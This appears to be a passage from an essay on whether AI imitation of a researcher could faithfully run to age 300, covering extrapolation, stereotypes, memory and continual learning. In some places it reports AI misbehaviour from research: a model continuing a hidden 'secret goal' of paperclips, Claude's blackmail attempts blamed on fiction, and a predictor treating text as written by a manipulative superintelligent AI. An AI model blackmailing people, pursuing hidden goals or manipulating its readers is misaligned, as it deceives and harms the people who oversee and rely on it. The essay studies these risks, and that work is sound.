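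Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of her. Over roughly 12,000 requests, it consulted her about 490 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 trials. They also prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often over time, and that events which would be very unlikely with the demonstrator (the person being imitated) in charge stay unlikely when the imitator takes over. The proofs assume that one of the imitator's models is exactly right, which they concede is often unrealistic, and that the demonstrator is always there to answer.

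The second assumption fails in a run to 300. At a hundred times human speed, the real researcher is about 42 when her simulated self turns 300. To answer properly, she would first have to read 950 million words about what has happened, which would take her more than seven years without sleep. Even then, she could offer only a 42-year-old's guess about what she would do at 300. The imitator would learn from her guess as if it were a correct demonstration, and the run would come to match her idea of a very old woman. The proofs would still hold, because they cover only how closely the imitator matches the demonstrator's answers.

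Ebtekar and Cohen's more recent design has the same limitation. Their agent seeks rewards but is built to treat a huge loss as possible, so once it is used to high rewards it avoids anything unfamiliar. When the expected reward falls too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor. They count a moment as novel if a short rule, applied step by step to the history, would stop at exactly that point, as "Stop when the age first passes 123" would. Ebtekar and Cohen allow the mentor to be a human or a trusted AI system, but no human has the relevant experience, and an AI mentor would need a source of information about 300-year-olds.

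The imitator's requests for help could still serve as a warning. If they became much more frequent after a certain subjective age, the operator would know roughly where the records stop determining behaviour, and could end the run there. This is only a possibility for now, because nobody knows how to build a practical version of the cautious imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, though they are reluctant to rely on it where a mistake could be catastrophic.

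### How neural networks extrapolate

A neural network's design and training make some continuations of the data more likely than others, although the network has no explicit list of weighted programs. Experiments on simpler problems give some idea of which continuations are more likely.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied basic networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Outside the range of the training data, these networks' predictions almost immediately became straight lines, whatever the true function did. Networks made of tanh units, whose response levels off, extrapolated well when the target function had the same levelling shape and the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other targets.

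Suppose people in the invented survey really follow the levelling curve, and a ReLU network learns it perfectly up to age 90. If the network then continues at the slope it has reached, it will predict about 71 at age 300 instead of the correct 65. A tanh network might come closer, but only because its designer happened to choose units that suited the curve. Neither prediction would be based on evidence about people over 90.

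Even when the true function was linear, the ReLU networks extrapolated it reliably only if the training data varied in every direction, and they did much worse if one input had always been the same. Xu and colleagues connect this to misleading correlations, such as photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. Human records have a similar gap because people age as they gain experience. A researcher who gains centuries of experience with the brain of a 30-year-old is already unlike anyone in the data at subjective age 90.

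*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on large image and text inputs that differed more and more from their training data. Across eight datasets, the predictions tended to move towards a constant, often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed internal constants determined the output. Some inputs, including ones designed to fool the network, did not follow this pattern.

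If an imitator behaved like this, the researcher would gradually lose whatever made her different from the average person in the training data. In the survey, her score at 300 would fall back to about 53, the average for people spread evenly between 20 and 90. A reader might think she had simply mellowed with age. But the experiments involved single predictions, mostly about images, and a language model that writes a life one word at a time may behave differently, even if no errors build up along the way.

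Recent work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, gives a mixed picture. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, a 2026 study of transformers that write short programs,

 the models occasionally solved problems just outside their training data, usually when a very similar problem was inside it. The study's explanation is that the pattern learned at the edge of the data stays valid for a short distance, after which the model's answers diverge widely from the true ones. An imitation that seems convincing at 130 would therefore be weak evidence about the same imitation at 300.

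It may help to extrapolate in small steps. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) tests a method that learns how one task differs from another and applies that difference repeatedly to reach tasks far outside the training range. After three or four steps, its error was a fifth to a half of a standard method's. For a human life, this would mean learning how people change from one decade to the next and applying that change 26 times. This assumes that the change from 240 to 250 follows the same rule as the change from 40 to 50, which the records do not determine.

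Transformers can sometimes find a rule that was missing from their training data. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) shows this with small networks and artificial puzzles, including one in which the next state of each cell in a row depends on the cell and its two neighbours. The networks could solve cases that they could not have solved by blending familiar examples. But for two of the eight patterns of three cells, training sometimes led to the intended rule and sometimes to a different rule that also fit the training data, and the result could depend on the random numbers used to start training. Similarly, two companies could train the same kind of model on the same researcher's records and get imitations that behave differently at 300.

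More varied training data can make the general solution more likely. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on simple mathematical functions. With little variety, the models learned a specialised solution that worked only for functions like those in training. With more, they switched to one that worked for the whole range of possible functions. This is a reason to include people whose lives changed drastically, such as emigrants, converts and long-term prisoners, in an imitator's training data, in the hope that it learns how experience changes people in general. It would still have no real example of anyone older than 122. The only older people in a language model's training text come from legends, fiction and speculation.

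## What the training text says about very old people

The legends and fiction in a language model's training text include many people older than 122. Methuselah dies at 969 in the Book of Genesis, and vampires, elves and wizards often live past 300. A few very old people appear in texts that present their ages as fact, such as Thomas Parr, an English farm labourer who was supposedly 152 when he died in 1635. A model trained to continue text can draw on all of this when it simulates someone that old.

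### Guessing where a text came from

Prompting a model is a form of conditioning. As Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a good predictor treats the prompt as text found in the world, infers what probably produced it, and predicts what would come next. The operator can condition only on text, not on the facts behind it. If the operator types "I am 300 years old", the model predicts the rest of a document containing those words, and most such documents are stories.

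Bayes' rule describes the inference:

P(source | text) = P(source) × P(text | source) / P(text)

P(source) is how common a kind of source is, P(text | source) is how often that kind of source produces this text, and P(text) is the sum of P(source) × P(text | source) over all kinds of source. The table applies the rule to first-person documents, with invented numbers.

| Source | Share of all documents | Chance of containing "I am 300 years old" | Share of documents that contain it |
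|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 58.8% |
| Hypothetical discussion | 1% | 2 in 10,000 | 11.8% |
| Machine-written text | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 29.4% |
| Sincere record of a real person | 84% | 1 in a billion | 0.005% |

As the stated age rises, sincere records fall from the great majority of documents to about one in 20,000, and those few are typing errors by people who meant to type 30.

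An operator might try to make the prompt more convincing by adding ten pages of dull working notes after the sentence. Suppose such notes follow the sentence in a fifth of the sincere records that contain it, a tenth of the machine-written texts, a thousandth of the fiction and a ten-thousandth of the hypothetical discussions. Applying the rule again gives 98% for machine-written text, 2% for fiction and 0.03% for a sincere record. The added realism mostly rules out fiction, but the text is still much more likely to come from a computer than from a real person aged 300.

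Real models contain no such table, and the numbers could be badly wrong without changing the result much. Nobody has ever been 300, so almost any other explanation of the text is more probable than a sincere record.

### Weary immortals

The closest match to the simulated researcher in literature is probably Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a 1922 play by Karel Čapek that Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. The run starts from almost the same premise as her story. In the version that *Would immortality be desirable part one* (2012) summarises, her father gives her an elixir at 42, and she lives another 300 years without ageing. She could then take a second dose, but she is bored with life and chooses to die.

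Bernard Williams made Elina famous among philosophers with his essay "The Makropulos Case", in which she is 342, detached and cold. He argued that an endless life would become intolerably boring, as hers did once everything that could happen to her and matter to someone of her character had already happened. On a weaker version of the argument, a few people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

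Williams explains Elina Makropulos's boredom by assuming that her character stays much the same. If her values had kept changing, she would have kept finding new things to want. His argument therefore can't easily explain a simulated researcher who grows bored and also stops caring about promises to strangers, since the second is a change in values. A model that has picked up the mood of the story could produce both, because a character tired of living forever might also be indifferent to people who will soon die.

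Jonathan Swift's Struldbruggs, in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), live forever but go on ageing. They become peevish and envious, and feel no affection for any descendant beyond their grandchildren. Once they turn 80, the law treats them as dead and bars them from positions of trust. After 200 years the language has changed so much that they can barely talk to their neighbours. Traces of Swift would be easier to spot than traces of Čapek, because a researcher with the health of a 40-year-old has no reason to forget common words, as the Struldbruggs do.

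Popular fiction is more varied. *Would immortality be desirable part one* contrasts Elina with Lazarus Long, the long-lived hero of several Robert Heinlein novels, who has a much better time. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of role-play in long conversations, includes the vampire Lestat as a character and describes his life as a constant search for adventure, fame and meaning. Still, the gloomy version is familiar enough to be a formula. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) includes a story by the language model Qwen3-235B about a scientist who halts ageing in the laboratory, in which GPT-5, used as a judge, identified the classic "immortality is a curse" arc.

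The best evidence that stock characters affect a model's behaviour comes from stories about AI. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author who can portray many characters, which they call personas. They started a reply for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips. This is the standard goal of dangerous AIs in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that the later training that turned the model into an assistant encouraged this goal.

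Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AIs made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved ones cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reports that Anthropic blames fiction found online for its own model's behavior. If stories about AIs can affect how a model portrays an AI, stories about immortals can probably affect how it portrays a woman of 300.

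### Whether the stories are evidence

A defender of the run can reply that authors draw on real psychology. Čapek had presumably met bored people, and novelists know what it is like to repeat a task too often or outlive a friend. A weary immortal could be a fair guess at how such experiences would affect someone over a much longer life, and a model that repeats the guess might produce something true about people.

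How far to trust the guess depends on what authors would have written if it were false. Suppose 60% of authors would make an immortal weary if long life made people weary, and 50% would do so if it didn't, because stories about contented immortals tend to have weak plots. One story about a weary immortal then multiplies the odds that long life makes people weary by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Ten such stories by authors who reached the idea independently would multiply the odds by about 6. If nine of those authors took the idea from the tenth, all ten stories together would still multiply the odds by only 1.2, however many copies are in the training text.

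Fiction would be better evidence if authors had a good record of predicting how people respond to conditions nobody had yet experienced. For example, novels about spending months in orbit, written before anyone had done so, could be compared with what astronauts later reported. Details that the plot didn't need would count for more than the ending, as would agreement between writers in traditions that had no contact with each other. Without such a record, the stories mainly show what people expect of a very long life.

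Expectations can also affect real lives. The researcher grew up with the same stories, and she might come to see herself as weary because she believes immortals are. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar theory from psychology about ordinary ageing, which holds that people absorb stereotypes about old age as children and that these shape how they see themselves once they are old. Whether an imitation that grows weary is faithful therefore depends on whether Čapek would have influenced the real woman in this way.

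### How models portray ordinary old age

Language models stereotype older characters at ages far below 122, the oldest recorded human age. Sojib and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 write 594 stories of about 500 words on everyday subjects such as online banking and making friends. The prompts asked for a story for a younger adult, an older adult or simply a person. When the prompt gave no age, the median protagonist was 30, and only 6% were between 40 and 59. The older protagonists had a median age of 72. Many of them had lost a spouse or followed familiar routines. Younger characters helped them in about 55% of their stories, while people their own age helped them in 8%. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur.

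Not all of the stories were bleak. Older protagonists solved the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories and younger ones in 57%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The stereotype often appeared as surprise, as when Margaret, who is named in the study's title, looks for a new career "despite her age". If a run continued in this style, it could make a researcher sound old in ways that have little to do with her.

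*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared language models' answers with a 2022 survey of people in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. In the survey, people aged 65 and over were less lonely than people aged 18 to 34, scoring about a point lower on a scale from 3 to 9. When Mistral Small 4 answered as individual respondents of a given age and country, it made the old lonelier than the young in France, Italy and Poland, however the researchers framed the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in Italy and Poland. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction right in all four countries, although it made both age groups less lonely than they were.

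Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the distribution of scores in each group directly, without playing anyone. In France, the real gap between old and young was −1.00. Terra's simulated respondents had a gap of −0.23, but its direct estimate was −0.95. Mistral's simulated gap was +0.93, and its direct estimate was −0.08. Both models' direct estimates of the gap were more accurate in every country, though DeepSeek was more accurate when it played the respondents. A model can therefore have better information about old people than its portrayals of them suggest. An imitation of a 300-year-old might likewise be more clichéd than the same model's direct forecast.

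Models exaggerate some effects of age and understate others. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), 600 personas with standard profiles became less outgoing and less open to experience with age, as people do, but the decline was much steeper. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025), elderly characters were hard to tell from middle-aged ones and rarely mentioned their health, while a simulated seven-year-old asked for coffee when tired. According to that paper, most of the training text probably came from internet users aged roughly 18 to 45. An imitation of a 300-year-old might therefore sound either bored and withdrawn, like Elina Makropulos, or like a 35-year-old with centuries of memories.

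### Stated age and accumulated age

An operator can simulate a 300-year-old in two ways. One is to write "You are 300 years old" in the prompt, which encourages the model to draw on stories about immortals. The other is to start the character at 40 and let the years accumulate. When a simulated researcher turns 123, an age no recorded human has reached, her diary looks much like it did the day before. Her earlier entries are still the best guide to what she will write next, so the model doesn't have to draw on vampire stories.

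Some research on shorter conversations supports the distinction. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that explicit labels may be more likely to trigger stereotypes than indirect cues such as names, because labels are more directly linked to generalisations about groups in the training text. That study tested race and gender, while *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), by Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, included age. They gave seven models the same questions with different cues about who was asking. The models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and advised them to see a doctor more than ten percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated the user's age.

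These results concern the age of the person asking, and a model might respond differently to the age of a character it is playing. Across age, gender and ethnicity, stating the attribute in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of 24 comparisons, while indirect cues from earlier conversations written by real people did so in 9. Three centuries of diary would contain far stronger hints, such as the funeral of a great-great-grandson, than a few old chats. Marks and colleagues describe a model that, after training on archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century.

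The two kinds of age are also often hard to separate in practice. Her whole past can't fit in the context window, so the operator will probably supply a summary, and a sensible summary would include her age. Omitting it would avoid the label, but a real woman of 300 would know her age and think about it, so the omission would change the conditions of the run. Comparing runs with different stated ages could show how much the label matters.

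### Unusual texts and machine authors

If the researcher is 40 in 2026, she turns 300 in 2286, so the model has to predict text from the future as well as text by someone impossibly old. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of their time mostly didn't try to predict future text, and instead wrote what someone in the present would write while pretending to be in the future. They gave a 2022 OpenAI model newspaper excerpts with altered dates. It often classified excerpts dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even when it had accepted the same ones with earlier dates. The results were erratic, though. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York dated July.

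One proposal is to label every training document with its true date and web address, so that an operator could ask the model for a text from a reliable source in 2286. Training a model on documents in date order might also teach it to predict later ones. Both methods could help with the date, but not with the imitated person's age.

A predictor may also classify the text as machine-written. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which was most likely played by human grandmasters if it dates from 1990 but almost certainly by computers if it dates from 2022. The simulated researcher's diary has the same problem, because no human has left a diary of 950 million words, but software can write one in a few months. The model may also identify the diary as its own output. Any continuation it writes is then a correct prediction of that output, so accurate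 prediction no longer keeps the diary close to what any real person would write.

They worry most about an operator asking for something so far beyond human ability, such as a complete solution to AI safety, that its most likely author would be a superintelligent AI trying to manipulate its readers. Feeding a model's output back in as the start of its next output increases this risk, because a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. They prefer many short runs in parallel and warn against asking for anything that no human society could produce.

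An ordinary machine author would be less dangerous but could still change the researcher, because machine fiction has recurring patterns. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI-written stories moralise more than human ones and more often end in inner understanding or acceptance, with 47% ending that way. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini wrote much the same plot for countries all over the world, with a hero who revives a community and restores some of its lost glory. A model that takes the diary for a novel might make the researcher cold, while one that takes it for machine-written fiction might make her serene, nostalgic and faithful to every promise at 300. The second portrayal would be no better as evidence about the real woman.

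Hubinger and colleagues consider removing AI-written text from the training data but doubt that anyone could do it thoroughly. In the invented example with the dull working notes, removing the AI-written documents raises the probability of fiction from 2% to about 96%, while the probability of a sincere record stays below 2%.

### Staying close to existing conditions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that imitating people works mainly in conditions close to those in which they already live. His argument concerns prediction rather than brain emulation. One example is asking a model for an article he will write in 2050. The article is useful only if it contains ideas nobody has had yet, so the model must generalise well beyond existing text. But if AI is going to take over before 2050 and the model generalises well enough to predict this, it will produce the writings of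 an AI pretending to be Wentworth. Nobody knows how much room there is between generalising too little and too much, so he recommends first asking for writing from the near future.

He measures the distance in bits, where each bit halves a probability. If a model gives humanity a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI, asking it for a world where humanity survives takes 5 bits. At 20 bits, or about one chance in a million, most worlds that satisfy the request may be ones where an asteroid or a nuclear war stopped AI first, and few may contain researchers quietly at work.

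One commenter objected that models have read plenty of fiction set in other worlds, so an operator could ask for someone who has spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly place. Wentworth answered that authors in our world wrote all of that fiction. The model would return what someone today imagines such a researcher would write, but the operator wants to learn what nobody today can imagine. He allowed that a model might learn how writing changes from year to year and carry the trend forward, because its training text spans many years. But if AI will eventually take over our world, the model has no examples from a world where that never happens. It also has no examples of a life without ageing, because nobody in the records has lived one.

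Another commenter replied that an improbable world isn't necessarily strange. Any particular sequence of rain and sunshine over several months is extremely unlikely, but each day's weather is ordinary and a model could easily continue the sequence. This is the best argument for letting the researcher's age accumulate, since each of her days is also ordinary. The commenter added that a sufficiently odd pattern might raise the probability the model assigns to something engineering the weather. A diary kept for 260 years by an author who doesn't age is such a pattern.

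Other replies described ways to avoid simulating long lives. One was to run thousands of copies of today's best researchers at once. Another was to have a simulated researcher wake up repeatedly on the same date, with written notes of all her earlier work but no memory of doing it. The operator would occasionally check her answers against the real researcher's. She could do centuries of work this way without aging, but nobody would learn what she would value at 300.

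## How the imitation remembers and learns over centuries

A simulated researcher who lives to 300 needs some way to retain three centuries of experience, while one who wakes on the same date every morning needs to retain very little of her past.

A language model takes in the past as text, so the size of a life can be measured in words. The estimate that the researcher says and writes 10,000 words a day is probably too low. Using short audio recordings of 2,197 people's daily lives, the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues estimated that women spoke 13,349 words a day on average and men 11,950. While repeating Mehl's 2007 study of whether women talk more than men, the team also unexpectedly found that people were speaking a few hundred fewer words a day each year, as he explains in University of Arizona News' *Are we talking less?*

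The researcher also reads, writes and listens. In conversation she would hear about as many words as she says, and an hour of reading would add roughly 14,000 more. So 20,000 words a day is a conservative estimate, and over 300 years it comes to about 2.2 billion.

Models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's older models fit 750,000 words into a million tokens, and at that rate her life comes to 2.9 billion tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the company's current models fit only about 555,000 words, which raises the total to almost 4 billion.

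The leading models can take in about a million tokens at once. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives 1,050,000 for OpenAI's model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The researcher's life would fill about 2,900 windows of a million tokens each at the older rate and 3,900 at the current one. A single window would hold roughly her last four weeks, counting only words and not what she saw or touched.

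### Making the window longer

The simplest remedy would be a window large enough for the whole life, but a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a window 4,000 times as long needs about 16 million times as many comparisons. Anthropic charges 25 cents per million tokens for text that Claude Fable 5.1 has already processed. At that price, supplying the researcher's whole past once would cost nearly $1,000, and the operator would have to do it many times each simulated day.

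Prices may fall, but models also use long texts less well than short ones. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, which the company calls context rot. This could matter even if every word of the researcher's past were available.

For example, she might trace her view of promises to an afternoon when she was nine. She lent her bicycle pump to a stranded cyclist, who promised to post it back. Her brother said she would never see it again. It arrived eleven days later, and she decided that she should keep her promises to strangers too. If the model fails to connect this story with a decision she faces at 300, two billion words later, she will reason about promises as if that afternoon had never happened, and a reader would think she no longer cared about it.

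A context window that worked perfectly could make the imitation remember more than a person would. Real people forget, and forgetting probably helps them forgive. An imitated researcher with a word-for-word record of every insult in three centuries might hold grudges that the real woman would have dropped.

### Summaries of summaries

Commercial systems such as Claude already summarise the earlier messages when a conversation approaches its length limit, to make room for new ones. An operator could do the same with the researcher's life, each time summarising the previous summary along with whatever has happened since.

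If the summary takes up a tenth of a million-token window, there is room for about 25 days of new experience before the next summary. That makes about 3,800 summaries between the ages of 40 and 300. By age 300, the summary has to cover her whole life in about 55,000 words, or about 185 words for each year.

The pump story might fare like this:

| Summary | Her age | What remains of the memory |
|---|---|---|
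| 1st | 40 | At nine she lent a pump to a stranded cyclist, who posted it back as promised. She decided that she owed strangers the same. |
| 40th | 42 | As a child she lent something to a stranger, who kept his promise to return it. She keeps her promises to strangers. |
| 600th | 81 | A childhood experience taught her that strangers keep their promises. |
| 1,500th | 142 | Tends to trust strangers. |
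| 2,000th | 176 | Used to trust strangers too easily, until one cheated her. |
| 3,800th | 299 | Is careful about commitments involving strangers. |

These entries are invented, but each is a reasonable summary of the one before and the events in between. The damage happens between the 40th and the 600th, when a duty she had accepted turns into a prediction about other people. Being cheated at 170 is a good reason to give up the prediction, but it would have been a poor reason to give up the duty, since one stranger's dishonesty doesn't release her from her promises to everyone else. Someone reading the transcript at the end would find a cautious woman who explains herself sensibly.

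Even a very reliable method loses most details over so many rounds. If each summary keeps a particular detail with probability q, the chance that it survives n summaries is qⁿ. With q = 0.999 and n = 3,800, that is about 2%. For a detail to have an even chance of lasting until she is 300, q would have to be about 0.9998. The calculation assumes that every round is equally risky, which may be too pessimistic, because once a sentence has settled into a compact form, the model might copy it unchanged for centuries. A realistic value for q can only come from measuring what survives when a model compresses a conversation.

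The real woman might well forget the pump too. But by then she would have spent decades keeping promises to strangers, and the habit would be in her brain even if she couldn't explain where it came from. The model's weights are fixed, so what happens to the simulated researcher is recorded only in the text. Once a conviction has dropped out of the summary, the model has to rely on what it learned in training about people in general.

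*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares the situation to a form of amnesia in which people remember only the distant past, from before the condition began, and whatever fits in their short-term memory, so the present always seems new to them. For the simulated researcher, the distant past is the model's training, and short-term memory holds about four weeks. Her summary is like a note that a patient has to rewrite every month from the previous version.

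### Looking things up

An operator could also keep the full diary on disk and have a search program fetch the relevant passages when she needs them. This method, called retrieval, leaves the original record intact, so at 300 the pump story would still include the eleven days and the brother.

Tablan and Taylor (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, show that a store of this kind can improve the performance of a model with fixed weights. After each task, their system turns feedback into short written rules and saves them. Agents built on Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 at first performed as well as versions without this memory, then outperformed them as the store filled. Each model also did better than its own memoryless version when it used the rules the other had collected.

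A memory that works well for tasks may still distort a person. If the search program returns ten passages of 500 words, the researcher sees about one part in 440,000 of her past with each search, so her answers depend heavily on which passages it returns. A program that looks for similar wording will tend to return bitter entries for a bitter question, and her reply will go into the diary as another bitter entry for later searches to find. An operator who installed better search software when she was 200 might change her opinions overnight without altering the diary.

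Storing rules instead of events carries another risk. After the stranger cheats her, the system might save the rule "check people's backgrounds before making commitments". She could keep following it for a century after losing any record of how unusual the incident was.

*RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing deployed language models, points out that someone can correct or delete a stored memory without retraining the model. Mistakes in stored memories are therefore easier to undo than mistakes in the weights. But whoever controls the store can also change what the researcher believes about her own life, and she would have nothing to check the altered memories against.

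### Why records may not be enough

All of these methods give the model text about the past without changing its weights. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that no amount of such text would make an imitator grow as a person does. He is concerned more with understanding than with lost information. A 15-year-old can become a world expert in some field in 20 years, and Byrnes thinks no system of notes could give the 15-year-old the same understanding without those years.

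His main example is a deep Q network, a kind of program that learned to play Atari games in 2013. It estimates how many points each possible move will eventually earn. As it plays, it compares its estimates with what happens next and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. It can start with random weights and learn to play at an expert level without any examples of expert play.

Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of a network that is learning to play the game *Breakout*. The training data covers a million steps, from random to competent play. The experimenter then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it continue the game by making the moves it predicts. The original network could keep improving for another 10 million moves and discover new strategies. Byrnes expects the imitation to stop improving at around the highest level of play in its training data.

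To keep up, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights, each building on the ones before. With its own weights frozen, it could do this only in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes its input. Byrnes calls this impossible.

Byrnes says Solomonoff induction could imitate a deep Q network as it keeps learning, because its candidate programs include the network itself and the rule for changing its weights. Given enough data, it would converge on that program and run it. Training a transformer searches only among computations that fit in a forward pass, which is one trip through its layers to produce one token. It finds the one that best fits the training data, and Byrnes doesn't expect any of them to contain a completely different learning program that runs for millions of steps.

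Byrnes makes the same distinction for a typical person called Joe. Language models are good at imitating Joe today. They are also good at imitating him after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, because they learned the subject in training. Byrnes thinks they can't imitate how Joe changes during the month, at least not in a way that would work for a subject missing from the training data. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand category theory students would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of something that nobody has yet understood.

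For the simulated researcher, Joe today is the 40-year-old on record. A model can also portray her at 60, because it was trained on a lot of writing by and about people of 60. It has no such writing to draw on for portraying her at 300, and if Byrnes is right, it can't get there by simulating the intervening years either. She might stay 40 indefinitely while her diary grows longer. Or she might write that two centuries of teaching had made her impatient with other people's claims on her, and the model would portray her as impatient from then on. That change would reflect the model's general ideas about what long experience does to people, since the teaching would have changed only the text.

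### Written notes and stored activations

One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that a model doesn't have to do all its learning in a single forward pass. It can write itself a note about where to look when it meets a certain kind of bug, and read the note the next time one appears. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for writing notes that prove useful.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which researchers remove everything about linear algebra from a model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He predicts that the model would fail at difficult questions that go beyond the books. Almost every sentence in them relates one unfamiliar idea to another, so a reader who knows none of the ideas can't get started. A human student has the same difficulty at first, but her brain changes as she works, and after a few weeks the sentences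 make sense. The model's weights would stay the same as it read, and its own notes would only give it more sentences to read. Byrnes adds that a student who could send her finished notes back in time to herself would still have to spend weeks learning the subject.

The commenter then pointed to the KV cache, where a transformer stores some of its activations from earlier tokens to use when processing later ones. In its effect on the next token, a change in the cache isn't so different in principle from a change in the weights. A model might therefore work out what a matrix is, store a rich representation of the idea and build on it afterwards.

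Byrnes replies that information never moves from a later layer to an earlier one, so the result of layer 7 at the 12th token can't reach layer 4 at the 72nd. If understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, each idea needs its own layers, and the number of layers limits how many new ideas can build on one another.

The commenter answered that writing gets around that limit because each word the last layer produces goes back into the first. A model could learn to write explanations that its own early layers can absorb quickly. Byrnes thought this brought the discussion back to textbooks, which already contain explanations by people who are good at explaining. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this sort of learning but still found it plausible that further training would produce it. Another participant sided with Byrnes, arguing that human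 learning involves a very long series of changes and that compressing it into about ten steps would probably fail in practice.

Networks with fixed weights can imitate some simple kinds of learning. A different commenter trained a small recurrent network, which carries a changing internal state from one step to the next, to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully until step 100, so it did extrapolate, but only to twice the training length. The rule also needs just a count and an average for each machine, whereas nobody can write down the rule by which a researcher changes her mind about promises.

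Weak continual learning evidently doesn't prevent discoveries. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that language models have reached new insights, even though a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than they do. The simulated researcher could therefore prove remarkable theorems at age 300, but that would be poor evidence that she had developed as the real woman would have.

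### Changing the weights

If a person's growth won't fit into text and activations, the operator can let the weights change, for instance by training the model on the researcher's diary every night. People seem to learn in roughly this way. According to *Language Models Need Sleep*, the brain begins to stabilise a new memory soon after learning, then replays recent patterns during sleep and moves them into longer-term storage.

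Training on new material can damage what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic interference. A decade of diaries about commercial negotiations might weaken whatever in the weights had made the researcher scrupulous. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the problem is less serious than it used to look. It does less damage in larger networks and in networks that begin with broad training. The old knowledge often survives in a network's earlier layers, and retraining the last layers can recover it. So the simulated researcher might behave as if she had changed her mind, even though most of what supported her old view was still in the model.

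Neural networks can also become worse at learning as training continues, a problem called loss of plasticity. Standard techniques reduce it, and some researchers think it comes mainly from artificially abrupt changes of task. It would be especially easy to misread in a run to age 300. If the imitated researcher became set in her ways at 250, an operator who knew Hanson's forecast of inflexible old emulations might think the imitation had succeeded, when the cause was an ordinary defect in training neural networks.

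Learning this way may also change what a network says more than what it does. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models from the Qwen3 family on twenty facts, one after another, and tested how well they could use the earlier facts after learning later ones. According to the paper, a model can recite a newly stored fact more easily than use it. The models answered unfamiliar questions better after training on varied examples than after strict repetition. If convictions behave like facts, the researcher might go on declaring that promises to strangers are binding while deciding particular cases as though they weren't, which readers would probably call hypocrisy.

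Operators have another reason not to change the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains that test results, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so a later change makes them out of date. The paper describes how a model can keep learning within limits fixed in advance, without altering the file its developers released. Any check on the researcher would go out of date in the same way. If her friends confirmed at the start that the imitation was just like her, their confirmation would apply only to the weights she had at 40.

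In February 2026, Sakana AI presented networks that read a document and immediately produce a small set of weight changes for a language model, without lengthy retraining. In November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, described a model that edited itself. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model had 27 billion parameters and access to its own weights and its graded answers to maths problems. It found an internal pattern that separated the answers it had finished from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

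None of this yet provides a memory that lasts a lifetime. *Memory for Large Language Models*, a July 2026 survey, calls large-scale lifelong memory without full retraining one of the central open problems. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that combining notes, retrieval and occasional weight updates may be enough, but also considers that something more basic may be missing. The brain's several kinds of memory work on overlapping timescales, from milliseconds to a lifetime, while language models have a sharp boundary between the current context and the weights.

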